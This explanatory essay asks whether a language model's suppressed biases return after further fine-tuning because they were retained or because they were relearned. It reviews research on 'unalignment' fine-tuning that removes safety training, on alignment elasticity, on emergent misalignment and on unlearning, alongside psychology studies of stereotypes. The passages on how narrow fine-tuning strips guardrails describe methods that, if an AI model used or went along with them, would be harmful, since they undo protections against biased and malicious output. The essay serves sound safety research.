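# Relearning or recovery: what it shows when a language model's suppressed attitudes return

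## What are relearning and recovery, and what do they explain?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, a good deal of which contains stereotypes about groups such as women, foreigners and old people. Developers train their models to stop voicing these stereotypes, but the stereotypes often return, sometimes quickly, when someone trains the model a bit further. Recovery and relearning are two explanations of that return. Recovery means that the model kept the attitude all along and the extra training uncovered it, whereas relearning means that the attitude was gone and the model acquired it again, helped by the information it still had about the stereotype's content.

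Relearning and recovery look much the same from the outside. Telling them apart requires some background on how developers train a model and how researchers measure its attitudes.

### How a model picks up an attitude and stops showing it

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. It picks up most of what it learns about the world at this stage, including what people say about one another. But a model fresh from pretraining does not really answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties.

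Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction fine-tuning, the examples are requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to respond in that format. Preference training comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Developers can also filter harmful content out of the data before any training begins, using methods described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is one way to make a model that was never exposed to a given attitude.

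Suppression is training that stops a model from expressing an attitude or a piece of knowledge, regardless of what changes inside the model. Much of it happens during preference training. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how pretrained models reflect the biases of their data, and how developers then fine-tune them to suppress blatantly racist or sexist output.

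### What an attitude is in a model, and how to measure it

Here, an attitude is a model's stable tendency to evaluate or treat a group, person or idea in a certain way. We infer it from the model's answers and choices, without claiming that the model has feelings or an inner life. Similarly, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines a character trait by behavioural tendencies rather than internal states, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) attributes beliefs to models only so far as doing so predicts what they do. A sceptic can accept those predictions and still deny that a model believes anything.

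The simplest way to measure a model's attitude is to ask about it directly, for example whether the model agrees that women are bad at managing people. Suppression usually targets such questions, so an unbiased answer shows little. Forced choices are a harder test. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) have a model write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then say which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. A single answer doesn't show bias, but over many such prompts an even-handed model should choose Ben for management about half the time, and choosing him consistently more often counts as bias.

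Their indirect task borrows from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how strongly people link two ideas. The model gets a shuffled list of words and writes either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that concern weddings) + (share of Ben's words that concern the office) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the list has seven wedding words and seven office words. A model that gives Julia all the wedding words and Ben all the office words scores 1. If each name gets five stereotypical words and two of the other kind, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

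All of these measures can mislead, because a model may have habits about the answer format that are unrelated to the topic. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate these habits from attitudes by using items that point in opposite directions. For example, a model might rate its agreement with "older colleagues slow a team down" and "older colleagues pick up new tools quickly" on a five-point scale. Half the difference between the two answers estimates the attitude, and half their sum, minus the scale's midpoint of 3, estimates the habit of agreeing. A model that answers 4 to both has an attitude score of 0 and an agreement score of 1, while a model that answers 4 and then 2 has an attitude score of 1 and an agreement score of 0. In their view, a measured tendency describes the model only if it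 shows up again across different items, framings and tasks.

### One invented case, followed through three models

A hypothetical model is pretrained on text full of offhand remarks that treat older employees as hopeless with new software. Its developer tests it on 100 pairs of equally qualified job applicants, one aged 28 and one aged 58, and the model picks the younger applicant 80 times. We will call this the original model.

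The developer fine-tunes it on several thousand even-handed decisions. Now it picks the younger applicant 50 times out of 100. This is the suppressed model. Some months later a customer fine-tunes it on 200 old hiring decisions from a firm that preferred the young, and the figure climbs back to 80. That return is a rebound, a word that should leave the explanation open. (Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use it more narrowly, for a faster return to the pretrained state in models with deeper alignment, and they take alignment to be superficial. Their usage already leans towards recovery.)

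Whether two hundred examples is few depends on the comparison, and the natural one is a third model, the never-trained control. It has the same size and design as the original and the same training data, minus every passage in which a writer treats older workers as slow. It keeps the textbook passages that describe the stereotype, so it can report what people say about older workers, but it picks the younger applicant about half the time. The developer gives the control the same even-handed fine-tuning, so that the two models differ only in whether they ever learned the attitude. The developer then trains the control on the customer's hiring decisions.

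If the control also reaches 80 after about 200 examples, the suppressed model's quick return owed nothing to its past. Any model with that background information would have learned the lesson as quickly, and the rebound is relearning. If the control needs 2,000 examples, something left over from the original learning gave the suppressed model a large head start, and the rebound is recovery. The definitions come down to one counterfactual question: **would the same further training have produced the attitude as fast in a model that had never held it?**

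An attitude's return can be part recovery and part relearning. If the control needs 400 examples, then what was left of the attitude halved the number of examples the suppressed model needed, and ordinary learning accounts for the rest. The definitions allow such mixtures, and I expect them to be common.

Knowing a stereotype means having information about what it says, while endorsing it means using it as a basis for one's own judgement. The control knows the stereotype from the textbook passages but doesn't endorse it. If the developer had removed those passages as well, the control would have had to learn what the stereotype says before it could act on it, and its slowness would no longer show that the suppressed model had kept an attitude. Whether knowledge and endorsement can be separated this neatly in a real model is disputed.

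Pretraining a large model twice is also very expensive, so researchers look for cheaper alternatives. One is to compare, within a single model, material it once learned with similar material it never learned. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) does this with learned and never-learned pairings, matched for exposure, and warns that the comparison can mislead because the model may simply have had more practice at answering that particular question, whatever the answer.

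### What "disposition" means here

Recovery depends on a disposition left over from the original learning. This is a lasting state of the model that would bring out the attitude under suitable conditions, even if the model shows no sign of it now. Philosophers have argued for decades over how to define dispositions, and two of their standard examples, both in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), closely fit this problem.

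The first example is a fragile glass in packing material. It survives being struck, but most people would still call it fragile, because the packing only keeps it from breaking. On the recovery explanation, suppression works like the packing. The second example is a dead electrical wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live at that moment. A test will find current, even though the wire was dead until the test began. On the relearning explanation, the extra training works like that device.

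Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. A developer could similarly say that the suppressed model is biased only after retraining. That description is fair, but the control might be biased after retraining too, so the developer still has to compare the two models.

Fine-tuning is an awkward test for a suppressed attitude because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and this change may create the attitude rather than reveal one that was already there. Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) argue in *Language Model Unalignment* that a good safety probe must not modify the behaviour or knowledge of the system it examines. They still favour fine-tuning as a probe, partly because a hostile prompt may itself push a model into acting harmfully.

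### A third possibility: the model only stops declining

Some suppression methods teach a model to decline to answer. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists "rejection fine-tuning" among the methods in use: the model learns to give responses such as "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted material. Further training may then only stop the model from declining. In the invented case, the 200 hiring decisions are all answers, so training on them may teach the model to answer instead of declining.

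A model with no biased attitude can still seem to rebound when it stops refusing to answer. Suppose a model declines all 100 hiring questions, and so never picks the younger applicant. After further training, it answers every question at random and picks the younger applicant about 50 times. A score that divides biased answers by all questions rises from 0 to about 50%, even though the model favours neither applicant. Counting refusals separately and checking the balance among the answers the model does give avoids this mistake. If those answers favour younger applicants as soon as the refusals stop, the refusals may have hidden an unchanged attitude, and the control is needed again.

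### Machine unlearning, the nearest well-studied case

Few experiments on attitudes have a proper control. More do in machine unlearning, which covers methods meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, such as one person's private records or instructions for making a weapon. Ren and colleagues set the problem up with the same three models as the hiring example: the original, the unlearned model, and an ideal model that developers retrain without the data. The aim is to make the unlearned model as close as possible to the ideal one. Researchers then often run a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model and check whether the forgotten content returns, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes. Despite the test's name, content that returns is not necessarily newly learned.

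Developers can't simply delete data from a trained model because, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses, a model is not a database. Nobody can find the part of the weights that holds one document and cut it out. Retraining from scratch without the data is the field's "gold standard", but even that has limits. A model that never saw a picture of Spiderman might still produce something like him, because models generalise from other material. A never-trained control may likewise show a little of an attitude that nobody put in its data.

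The standard is harder to apply to attitudes. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two goals that are usually both called unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples. Unlearning removes a whole behaviour or concept, so the right comparison is a model trained on no instance of it. Removing the influence of 50 ageist web pages is untraining, and it may change nothing if thousands of similar pages remain. To unlearn ageism, someone would have to decide which passages in a very large training set count as instances of it. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that this may be impossible in practice.

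Their definition compares the two models' weights, allowing for the randomness of training. If the weights are indistinguishable, any further training must affect both models alike, so a gap in relearning speed proves that the unlearning was incomplete. Ren and colleagues compare outputs instead. Two models can give the same outputs now and still behave differently after training on 200 examples, so a suppressed model can pass every test its developer runs and keep the attitude.

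### What a developer should infer from a rebound

Whether relearning or recovery explains the attitude's return matters for judging the suppressed model as it was before retraining, and for deciding what to fix. It makes no difference to a job applicant assessed by the retrained model, which favors younger people either way.

Recovery means that suppression changed how the model expresses the attitude but left at least part of its basis in place. The model already in use may then show the attitude in tasks that the suppression training never covered, so the developer should look for a method that also removes the basis, or filter the pretraining data next time. Relearning means that suppression worked about as well as never teaching the attitude. A different suppression method would then help little against this kind of retraining, and the more useful safeguard is to control who may fine-tune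 the model and on what data.

The developer could also try to remove the stereotype knowledge itself, but that would make the model less useful. Bhardwaj and Poria note that a model that can explain how factories make aspirin may also be able to explain how to make methamphetamine, and that removing the second ability may damage the first. Similarly, a model with no information about ageist stereotypes would be little help to someone trying to recognise age discrimination. A developer who mistakes relearning for recovery may remove useful knowledge needlessly or abandon a suppression method that worked. The opposite mistake leaves a biased model in use after it has passed its tests.

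## Why does a fast return not settle the question?

In the hiring example, the developer could tell recovery from relearning because it had a never-trained control. Most published experiments on returning behaviour lack one. In these experiments, a model changed back after very little training, but the speed alone does not prove that the old behaviour was there all along. Two studies in particular, one from 2023 on bias in chatbots and one from 2024 on a property called elasticity, can be read as evidence that it was, though later work has complicated that reading of both.

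### Biased answers after training on something else

Bhardwaj and Poria wanted to know what safety training leaves in place. They fine-tuned seven chat models on harmful requests paired with answers that complied, then tested the models for bias, which was not the subject of the fine-tuning. They used 1,960 examples for each of the six models with downloadable weights and 100 for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

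The bias test has 101 questions: 20 on politics, 21 on race, 20 on gender and 40 on religion. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was biased.

| Model | Biased answers before | Biased answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 11 | 75 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 10 | 65 |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 57 |
| Vicuna-1-7B | 47 | 61 |
| Vicuna-1-13B | 65 | 66 |
| Vicuna-2-7B | 72 | 63 |
| Vicuna-2-13B | 45 | 34 |

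(7B means seven billion weights. Llama-2-chat is a chat model from Meta with extensive safety training. Vicuna is an open model that learned to imitate ChatGPT from conversations that users had shared.)

The pattern fits the idea of uncovering. The models with serious safety training started near 11 and ended between 57 and 75, while the Vicuna models started high and mostly changed little or fell. Bhardwaj and Poria attribute this to Vicuna's lack of safety training, which left it with no guardrails against bias to remove. The Vicuna results also count against the simpler explanation that training on harmful requests makes every model more biased. Vicuna-2-7B had little room to rise on politics, race and gender, where it already gave 57 biased answers to 61 questions, but on religion it had plenty of room and still fell from 15 to 9.

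Vicuna is still the wrong comparison because it gave biased answers openly from the start. Its results show how this training affects a model that already displays the bias. The open question is how the training affects a model that knows the stereotypes but doesn't act on them, and the experiment didn't include such a model.

Some of the questions also test knowledge. One asks whether an engineering job or a secretarial job is "most commonly associated with males". The retrained ChatGPT matched engineering to men and secretarial work to women. A model can give that answer just by knowing the stereotype, without endorsing it. Psychologists have long studied the difference between knowing a stereotype and endorsing it in people.

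On other questions, declining is almost the only unbiased answer. One asks the model to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump for effective leadership. A model that chose at random would still name a preference and would probably count as biased. ChatGPT's score on the political questions went from 2 to 20, the maximum, while its score on gender only went from 6 to 8. Politics therefore accounts for 18 of its 45 additional biased answers, and those 18 may only mean that the model had stopped declining. When asked to guess the race of a rich neighbour, the retrained ChatGPT gave a list of probabilities that add up to 1.8 rather than 1, which hardly looks like a settled view that had been suppressed.

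As precautions, Bhardwaj and Poria used a low learning rate and a single pass through the data for the open models, and checked that scores on general benchmarks barely changed. But those benchmarks cover common sense, school and professional subjects, and popular falsehoods, so they would not detect a new preference between groups. Bhardwaj and Poria also suspect that around 2,000 examples may change ChatGPT's internal properties more than they uncover them.

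### Training can create what it seems to uncover

That suspicion looks better supported now than it did in 2023. Training a model on something narrow and harmful, such as deliberately insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that this happens even in models without safety training, which had no guardrails for the new training to remove.

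*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one account of this effect, in which the training data serves as evidence about its author. A model that trains on competent but harmful work revises its general estimate of what kind of author it is imitating, and that estimate affects its answers on every topic. If this account applies to Bhardwaj and Poria's experiment, hundreds of obliging answers to harmful requests taught the models to write like someone with no scruples, who would also answer loaded questions about race and religion. A never-trained control with the same background knowledge might do the same, in which case the result would count as relearning under the definitions used here.

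Even harmless training data can make a model give misaligned answers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the models carried the behaviour over into settings where it was wrong. On tests of gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% after. Someone who saw only these figures could easily conclude that fine-tuning had exposed hidden sexism.

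Pretraining on different text does not prevent the effect either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining data differed in its discussion of AI, including one trained on filtered text. All four became misaligned after each of three kinds of narrow harmful fine-tuning. This shows that models pretrained on quite different data can behave similarly after the same fine-tuning, but it does not directly test Bhardwaj and Poria's result, because the filtering did not target stereotypes about social groups.

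A simple improvement would be to train a second copy of each model on harmless data and subtract the change in its scores. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) does this with insecure and secure code, because any narrow fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's good behaviour. Bhardwaj and Poria had only the scores from before and after fine-tuning. A harmless-data control would remove the general effect of fine-tuning, but it would not show whether the remaining change was recovered or newly learned.

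Llama-2-chat may well have kept some bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that newer safety-trained models still stereotype in tasks that don't look like bias tests, though not when the prompt does look like one. The study also excludes refusals from its bias score. Its results are better evidence of leftover bias than a jump from 11 to 75, because nobody changed the models' weights to get them.

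### Elasticity: a theory of why models go back

Ji and colleagues go further than Bhardwaj and Poria by offering a reason to expect recovery. Their theory has attracted wide attention, and their paper on it won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The theory starts from the fact that a model which predicts text well can also store it in few bits. A word to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress the data. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by fitting its largest dataset well, even if that means fitting a small one less well.

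Pretraining data is vastly larger than the data developers use for alignment, that is, for training a model to behave as they want. Ji and colleagues add a third dataset, the new fine-tuning data, which is smaller still. Their theorem concerns what happens as this new dataset grows. Let R be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. Then, up to a constant factor,

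rate of change in fit to the alignment data = R × rate of change in fit to the pretraining data

If R is 10,000, a small amount of new training disturbs the alignment roughly 10,000 times as fast as it disturbs the results of pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same pull acts on both springs, but the soft one stretches much further than the stiff one.

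The proof relies on some strong assumptions. It assumes that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation of their work. It also treats the model as an ideal compressor of all three datasets pooled together. This does not account for the order of training, which matters because real models train on data in sequence and the latest examples can have a disproportionate influence.

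The theory does predict recovery. If it is right, a suppressed model would drift back to a biased pretrained state, while a never-trained control would drift back to an even-handed one and would need much more training to become biased. Testing such a control could show the prediction to be wrong, but the experiments do not include one.

### What the elasticity experiments compared

In the central experiment, Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, which were favourable film reviews in one version and safe answers in another. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on 100 to 2,000 "negative" examples (hostile reviews or unsafe answers). Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began. The decline slowed after the first few hundred negative examples.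 Ji and colleagues interpret the steep part as a pull back toward the pretrained state and the flat part as the model's resistance to leaving that state.

Ji and colleagues also compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and found that the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Among versions of TinyLlama pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), those with more pretraining did the same. The pattern also held when the hostile reviews came first.

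Faster learning would explain much of this without any tendency to return to an earlier state. Larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn anything new, and more pretraining gives a model more knowledge of what hostile reviews are like. The positive examples could have an effect for a similar reason, since ten thousand favourable reviews teach a model a great deal about film reviews in general, which could help it learn to write hostile ones faster. A comparison attitude, taught to the same models in the same way but never suppressed, would show how much of the speed is ordinary learning.

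In another experiment, the researchers saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained each version on answers written by another version. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers (backwards) gave a lower training loss, meaning smaller prediction errors, than training the earlier version on the later one's answers (forwards). For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the losses were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Some of the other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different target answers. If the earlier version's answers were simply more predictable, the backwards loss would be lower even if the model had no tendency to return to its earlier state.

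### What later work on elasticity adds

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found more direct signs that fine-tuning can move a model back toward its pretrained version. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on harmless instructions and compared examples that called for large changes to the weights with examples that called for moderate ones. The large-change examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions. On a standard measure of the distance between two models' predictions, Llama-3.1-8B ended 0.51 from its pretrained version, compared with 0.68 after the moderate examples.

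The changes to the weights correlated only weakly with the direction of the pretrained model, at 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer and not at all in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues also note that the large-change examples were mostly questions with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. Some of the movement may therefore have more to do with answer length than with values.

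Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the two-stage design in both directions. Models trained to be safe soon became unsafe again, and models trained to misbehave soon behaved well again. In both cases, this happened regardless of how long the first stage had lasted. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that deeper alignment brings a faster return. They also make it harder to read a fast return as a sign of hidden character, since models go back to good behaviour just as readily.

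They also found that the speed depends on how the suppression was taught. They trained copies of the same models to handle dangerous requests safely, using four sets of answers. In the narrowest set, every answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second had ten such sentences, the third had varied answers written by another model, and the fourth had those answers rewritten in ten styles. Copies trained on the narrower sets lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the second stage of training used ordinary instruction data. Since all the copies of a given model had the same pretraining, and therefore the same possible leftovers, the difference in speed came from the suppression.

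Their most interesting experiment adds a third stage. They trained a model on 8,192 examples, reversed the training until its behaviour returned to the starting level, and then gave it the original examples again. Longer training in the first stage made the third stage faster, even though all the models entered it with matched scores, so something from the first stage had survived the reversal. A check on Gemma-2-2B supports this. The model's typical probability for each token of the original safe answers was about 25% with no first stage, and about 35% after a long first stage and the reversal.

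A fast return is good evidence that a trace remains, but it doesn't show what kind. A model trained on thousands of safe answers learns their phrasing as well as the habit of giving them. If reversal removes the habit but leaves the phrasing, the model will still relearn the habit faster. Likewise, a model with a suppressed stereotype may return to it quickly because it kept detailed knowledge of the stereotype's content.

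### How much a fast return is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should shift someone's view between two explanations. Here, one explanation is that the model retained the attitude, and the other is that it retained only the knowledge.

odds of retention after = odds of retention before × P(fast return if retained) / P(fast return if only known)

Suppose that a suppressed model that retained the attitude has a 0.95 probability of a fast return. A model that retained only the knowledge already has most of what it needs to relearn the attitude, so suppose that its probability is 0.90. A fast return then multiplies the odds that the model retained the attitude by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who began at 50% should end at 51.4%. Doubling the odds would take thirteen independent observations, and experiments on similar models are not independent.

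The same fast return is strong evidence against a different explanation, that the model had neither the attitude nor the knowledge. If such a model has only a 0.05 probability of a fast return, the return counts against this explanation by a factor of 19. I suspect fast returns persuade people largely because of this comparison, since they do show that the model had something left.

With these numbers, a slow return would be stronger evidence than a fast one. The probability of a slow return is 0.05 if the attitude was retained and 0.10 if it was only known, so seeing one would halve the odds of retention.

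A defender of the recovery reading should dispute the figure of 0.90 for how often models that merely know a stereotype take it up quickly. If they did so only 30% of the time, the factor would be 3.2, and a fast return would be respectable evidence of recovery. Because the figure describes models that never held the attitude, it has to come from experiments on those models rather than from closer study of the suppressed one.

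### A toy model

A small calculation shows why knowledge alone can produce nearly all of the speed. Let L be the log-odds that a model gives the stereotyped answer. At L = 0 the two answers are equally likely, at L = 4 the model gives the stereotyped one about 98% of the time, and at L = −4 about 2% of the time. Suppose that

L = w × k − m

Here w is the model's endorsement of the stereotype and k is its knowledge of it. The two are multiplied, so neither has any effect without the other. The last term, m, is a mask, meaning a learned habit of avoiding the stereotyped answer whatever the values of w and k.

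Three models start at L = −4. The first has retained the attitude under a thick mask (w = 1, k = 4, m = 8), the second has the knowledge without the endorsement (w = 0, k = 4, m = 4), and the third has neither (w = 0, k = 0, m = 4). All three give the stereotyped answer 2% of the time, so no test of their current answers to this question can distinguish them.

Now someone trains each model to give the stereotyped answer. Training by gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to how strongly L depends on it. Raising w by a small amount raises L by k times that amount, so w moves in proportion to k, and the effect on L is proportional to k². By the same reasoning k contributes w², and the mask contributes 1. Altogether,

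change in L = step size × (k² + w² + 1)

The step size also depends on the model's current error, which is the same for all three because they start with the same answers. This is a simple case of a general formula that Huang and colleagues derive for one step of training. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested formulas of this kind on 14 language tasks and found that they often describe real fine-tuning reasonably well when the task is phrased as filling in a missing word.

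With a step size of 0.01, the model that retained the attitude goes from −4 to about −3.82, the one with knowledge alone goes to −3.83, and the one with neither goes to −3.99. Their initial speeds are 18, 17 and 1. Continuing in very small steps until each model gives the stereotyped answer half the time produces these results:

| Model | Initial speed | Training needed to reach 50% | L with the mask removed and no retraining |
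|---|---|---|---|
| Retained attitude | 18 | 1 (reference) | 4 |
| Knowledge only | 17 | about 1.15 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | about 20 | 0 |

The conclusion depends on the choice of control. A researcher who compares the retained model with one that has neither quality finds an eighteenfold difference in initial speed and reports recovery, while a colleague who compares it with the knowledge-only model finds a 6% difference and reports relearning. Both measurements are correct. In the hiring example, the colleague's control is the model that kept the textbook passages about ageism. The interpretation of an experiment with a never-trained control therefore depends on exactly what the control never saw.

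The toy model also accounts for the trace that Huang and colleagues found. Two models with no endorsement and the same log-odds can still differ in k. If k is 4 in the first and 3 in the second, their speeds are 17 and 10, so the first has a head start from its past even though it has no attitude.

These results depend on the values chosen for w and k. The retained model is faster than the knowledge-only model by a factor of 1 + w²/(k² + 1). With w = 1 and k = 4, that factor is about 1.06. With w = 4 and k = 1 it is 9, and speed would be a good guide to retention even with a control that knows the stereotype. So the calculation shows that speed can be uninformative, and that it will be when knowledge accounts for most of the speed, but not how often that happens in real models.

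The model with neither quality is also slower than it should be. When w and k are both zero, raising only one leaves their product at zero, so training can only weaken the mask. A real model would start to learn the stereotype's content from the training examples. The disadvantage is probably real, but the factor of 20 is too large.

### Taking off the mask and looking elsewhere

The last column of the table suggests that removing the mask is a better test than speed. The attitude returns about as fast in the knowledge-only model as in the model that retained it, but when the mask is removed, the knowledge-only model resembles the one that has neither the knowledge nor the attitude.

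Suppose the models in the toy example were also suppressed on a second attitude, towards foreigners, with the same w, k and mask, but were not retrained on it. If someone removes the mask, the model that retained this attitude goes to L = 4 and gives the stereotyped answer 98% of the time. The model that only knows the stereotype goes to L = 0 and gives that answer 50% of the time. This gap is much easier to detect than a 6% difference in speed.

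It is hard to remove the mask without teaching the attitude, and retraining on hiring decisions does this badly. By the time the retained model favours younger applicants half the time, its mask has fallen only from 8 to 7.8, because nearly all the change was in endorsement and knowledge. Its attitude towards foreigners is then at L = 4 − 7.8 = −3.8, so it still barely shows. A held-out test retrains a model on some suppressed items and checks whether the others return. In such a test, this model would appear to have lost its attitude towards foreigners, even though it had kept it in full.

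Bhardwaj and Poria's design has an advantage here because they weakened the guardrails with material on another subject and then looked at attitudes they had not trained.

Even that design would fail if different attitudes share the same w. For example, w might be a general readiness to rely on stereotypes, which training on any stereotype raises. Retraining the knowledge-only model on hiring until it reaches 50% then lifts the shared w from 0 to about 0.92. With the mask gone, its attitude towards foreigners is at L = 0.92 × 4, or about 3.7, so it gives a stereotyped answer 97.5% of the time. The model that had retained the attitude from the start would have scored 98.2% without any retraining. The knowledge-only model's attitude towards foreigners therefore looks as if it had been hidden all along, although the retraining created it.

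Researchers disagree about how far real models share such a quantity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports extensive sharing. It found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training drew on one small set of internal features, which existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking those features during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, find no general direction of misalignment that carries over from one fine-tuned model to another. Instead, they predict the spread from how close a test question is to the training data in the model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malicious answers.

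If Li and colleagues are right, a researcher can reduce the problem by choosing a second attitude far from the retraining data. But the further away it is, the less likely the same mask covered it. It is safer to put a knowledge-only control through the same procedure and check whether the second attitude also appears in the control.

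## Is knowing a stereotype different from holding it?

The relearning explanation assumes that a model can know a stereotype without acting on it. The never-trained control in the hiring example is in that state by design, and if the relearning explanation is right, the suppressed model is too. But if knowing a stereotype amounts to holding it, no model can be in that state, and a suppressed model that can still describe the stereotype has kept the attitude. Psychologists have debated the same distinction in people for decades.

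### Shared knowledge, different beliefs

Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, ran three studies with white psychology students in the United States. In the first, 40 students anonymously listed the content of the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it. They then filled in a questionnaire on racial attitudes, and Devine split them at the middle score into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced group. The two groups wrote similar lists. Poverty appeared in 80% of the more prejudiced group's lists and 75% of the less prejudiced group's, and aggression in 60% of both. None of the differences was statistically significant, and two judges could not tell which group had written the lists. But with about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Laziness, for example, appeared in 55% of the more prejudiced group's lists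 and 75% of the less prejudiced group's.

In the third study, 67 students wrote down their own thoughts about Black Americans, again anonymously, and this time the groups differed. Hostility or violence came up in 60% of the more prejudiced students' answers and 9% of the less prejudiced students' answers. The less prejudiced students mostly wrote about equality or contradicted the stereotype.

These two studies support the distinction, because people with similar knowledge of the stereotype gave different answers when asked for their own view. Devine's second study complicates this. Devine flashed words at the edge of students' vision for 80 milliseconds, too briefly for them to read. For each student, either 20% or 80% of the words related to the stereotype, and none mentioned hostility. The students then read about Donald, a man of unstated race who did ambiguous things such as withholding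 his rent until someone repainted his apartment. Students who had seen more stereotype-related words rated him as more hostile (7.52 against 6.87 on a scale from 0 to 10). The effect did not differ reliably between the more and the less prejudiced students.

Devine concluded that an automatic effect like this is a poor test of prejudice, because using it as one confuses knowing a stereotype with being prejudiced. Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticised her evidence on several grounds. One weakness is that 78 students are too few to show that two groups respond equally. If Devine is right, however, knowing a stereotype can affect the judgement of someone who rejects it, so one biased judgement does not prove that the person endorses the stereotype.

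### What does an association test measure?

The argument later moved to the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures using two keys. In one round, "white" and "pleasant" share a key while "Black" and "unpleasant" share the other. In another, the pairings are swapped. Someone who sorts faster in the first round gets a score that favours white people. Psychologists disagree about whether the score reflects that person's attitude or only the associations they have met in their surroundings.

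Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, argued that people's scores on the test reflect their surroundings. In their experiments, the scores did not correlate with the attitudes people stated. Stated preferences predicted whether participants took an apple or a candy bar, but test scores did not. Exposing people to new pairings changed their scores but not their stated attitudes. *Comparing Versions of the IAT* groups Karpinski and Hilton with Arkes and Tetlock (2004) as researchers who regard cultural knowledge as contaminating the test.

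Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, drew a slightly different distinction between knowing an association and holding it. Someone with a peanut allergy knows that most people like peanuts, but that knowledge plays no part in their own evaluation of peanuts. Olson and Fazio called such associations extrapersonal. In their view, an association could be part of a person's attitude even if the person had not consciously accepted it, since people can form attitudes from information they never agreed with. Their personalised version of the Implicit Association Test replaces the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like". White participants showed less racial bias on this version than on the original, and in two further experiments its results matched stated attitudes and intentions more closely.

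Nosek and Hansen (2008) replied in *The associations in our heads belong to us* with seven studies and more than 100,000 test sessions. They asked people which of two things they preferred, and which the average person or their culture preferred. In the largest study, which covered 95 topics, test scores had a median correlation of 0.36 with people's own preferences and 0.04 with perceived cultural preferences. The second correlation fell to almost nothing after controlling for people's own preferences. When they repeated the comparison of apples and candy bars with 371 people, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.03 respectively. They think the personalised test is flawed because its labels encourage people to evaluate the items instead of just sorting them, which alone could bring the scores closer to stated attitudes.

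These results are strong evidence against the idea that the test mainly measures what people think their culture prefers, but weaker evidence against cultural influence in general. A correlation only reflects differences between people, so it would not change if a shared culture raised everyone's score by the same amount. People may also absorb associations that they cannot report when asked what their culture prefers. Nosek and Hansen accept this second point and suspect that such cultural experience shapes the scores.

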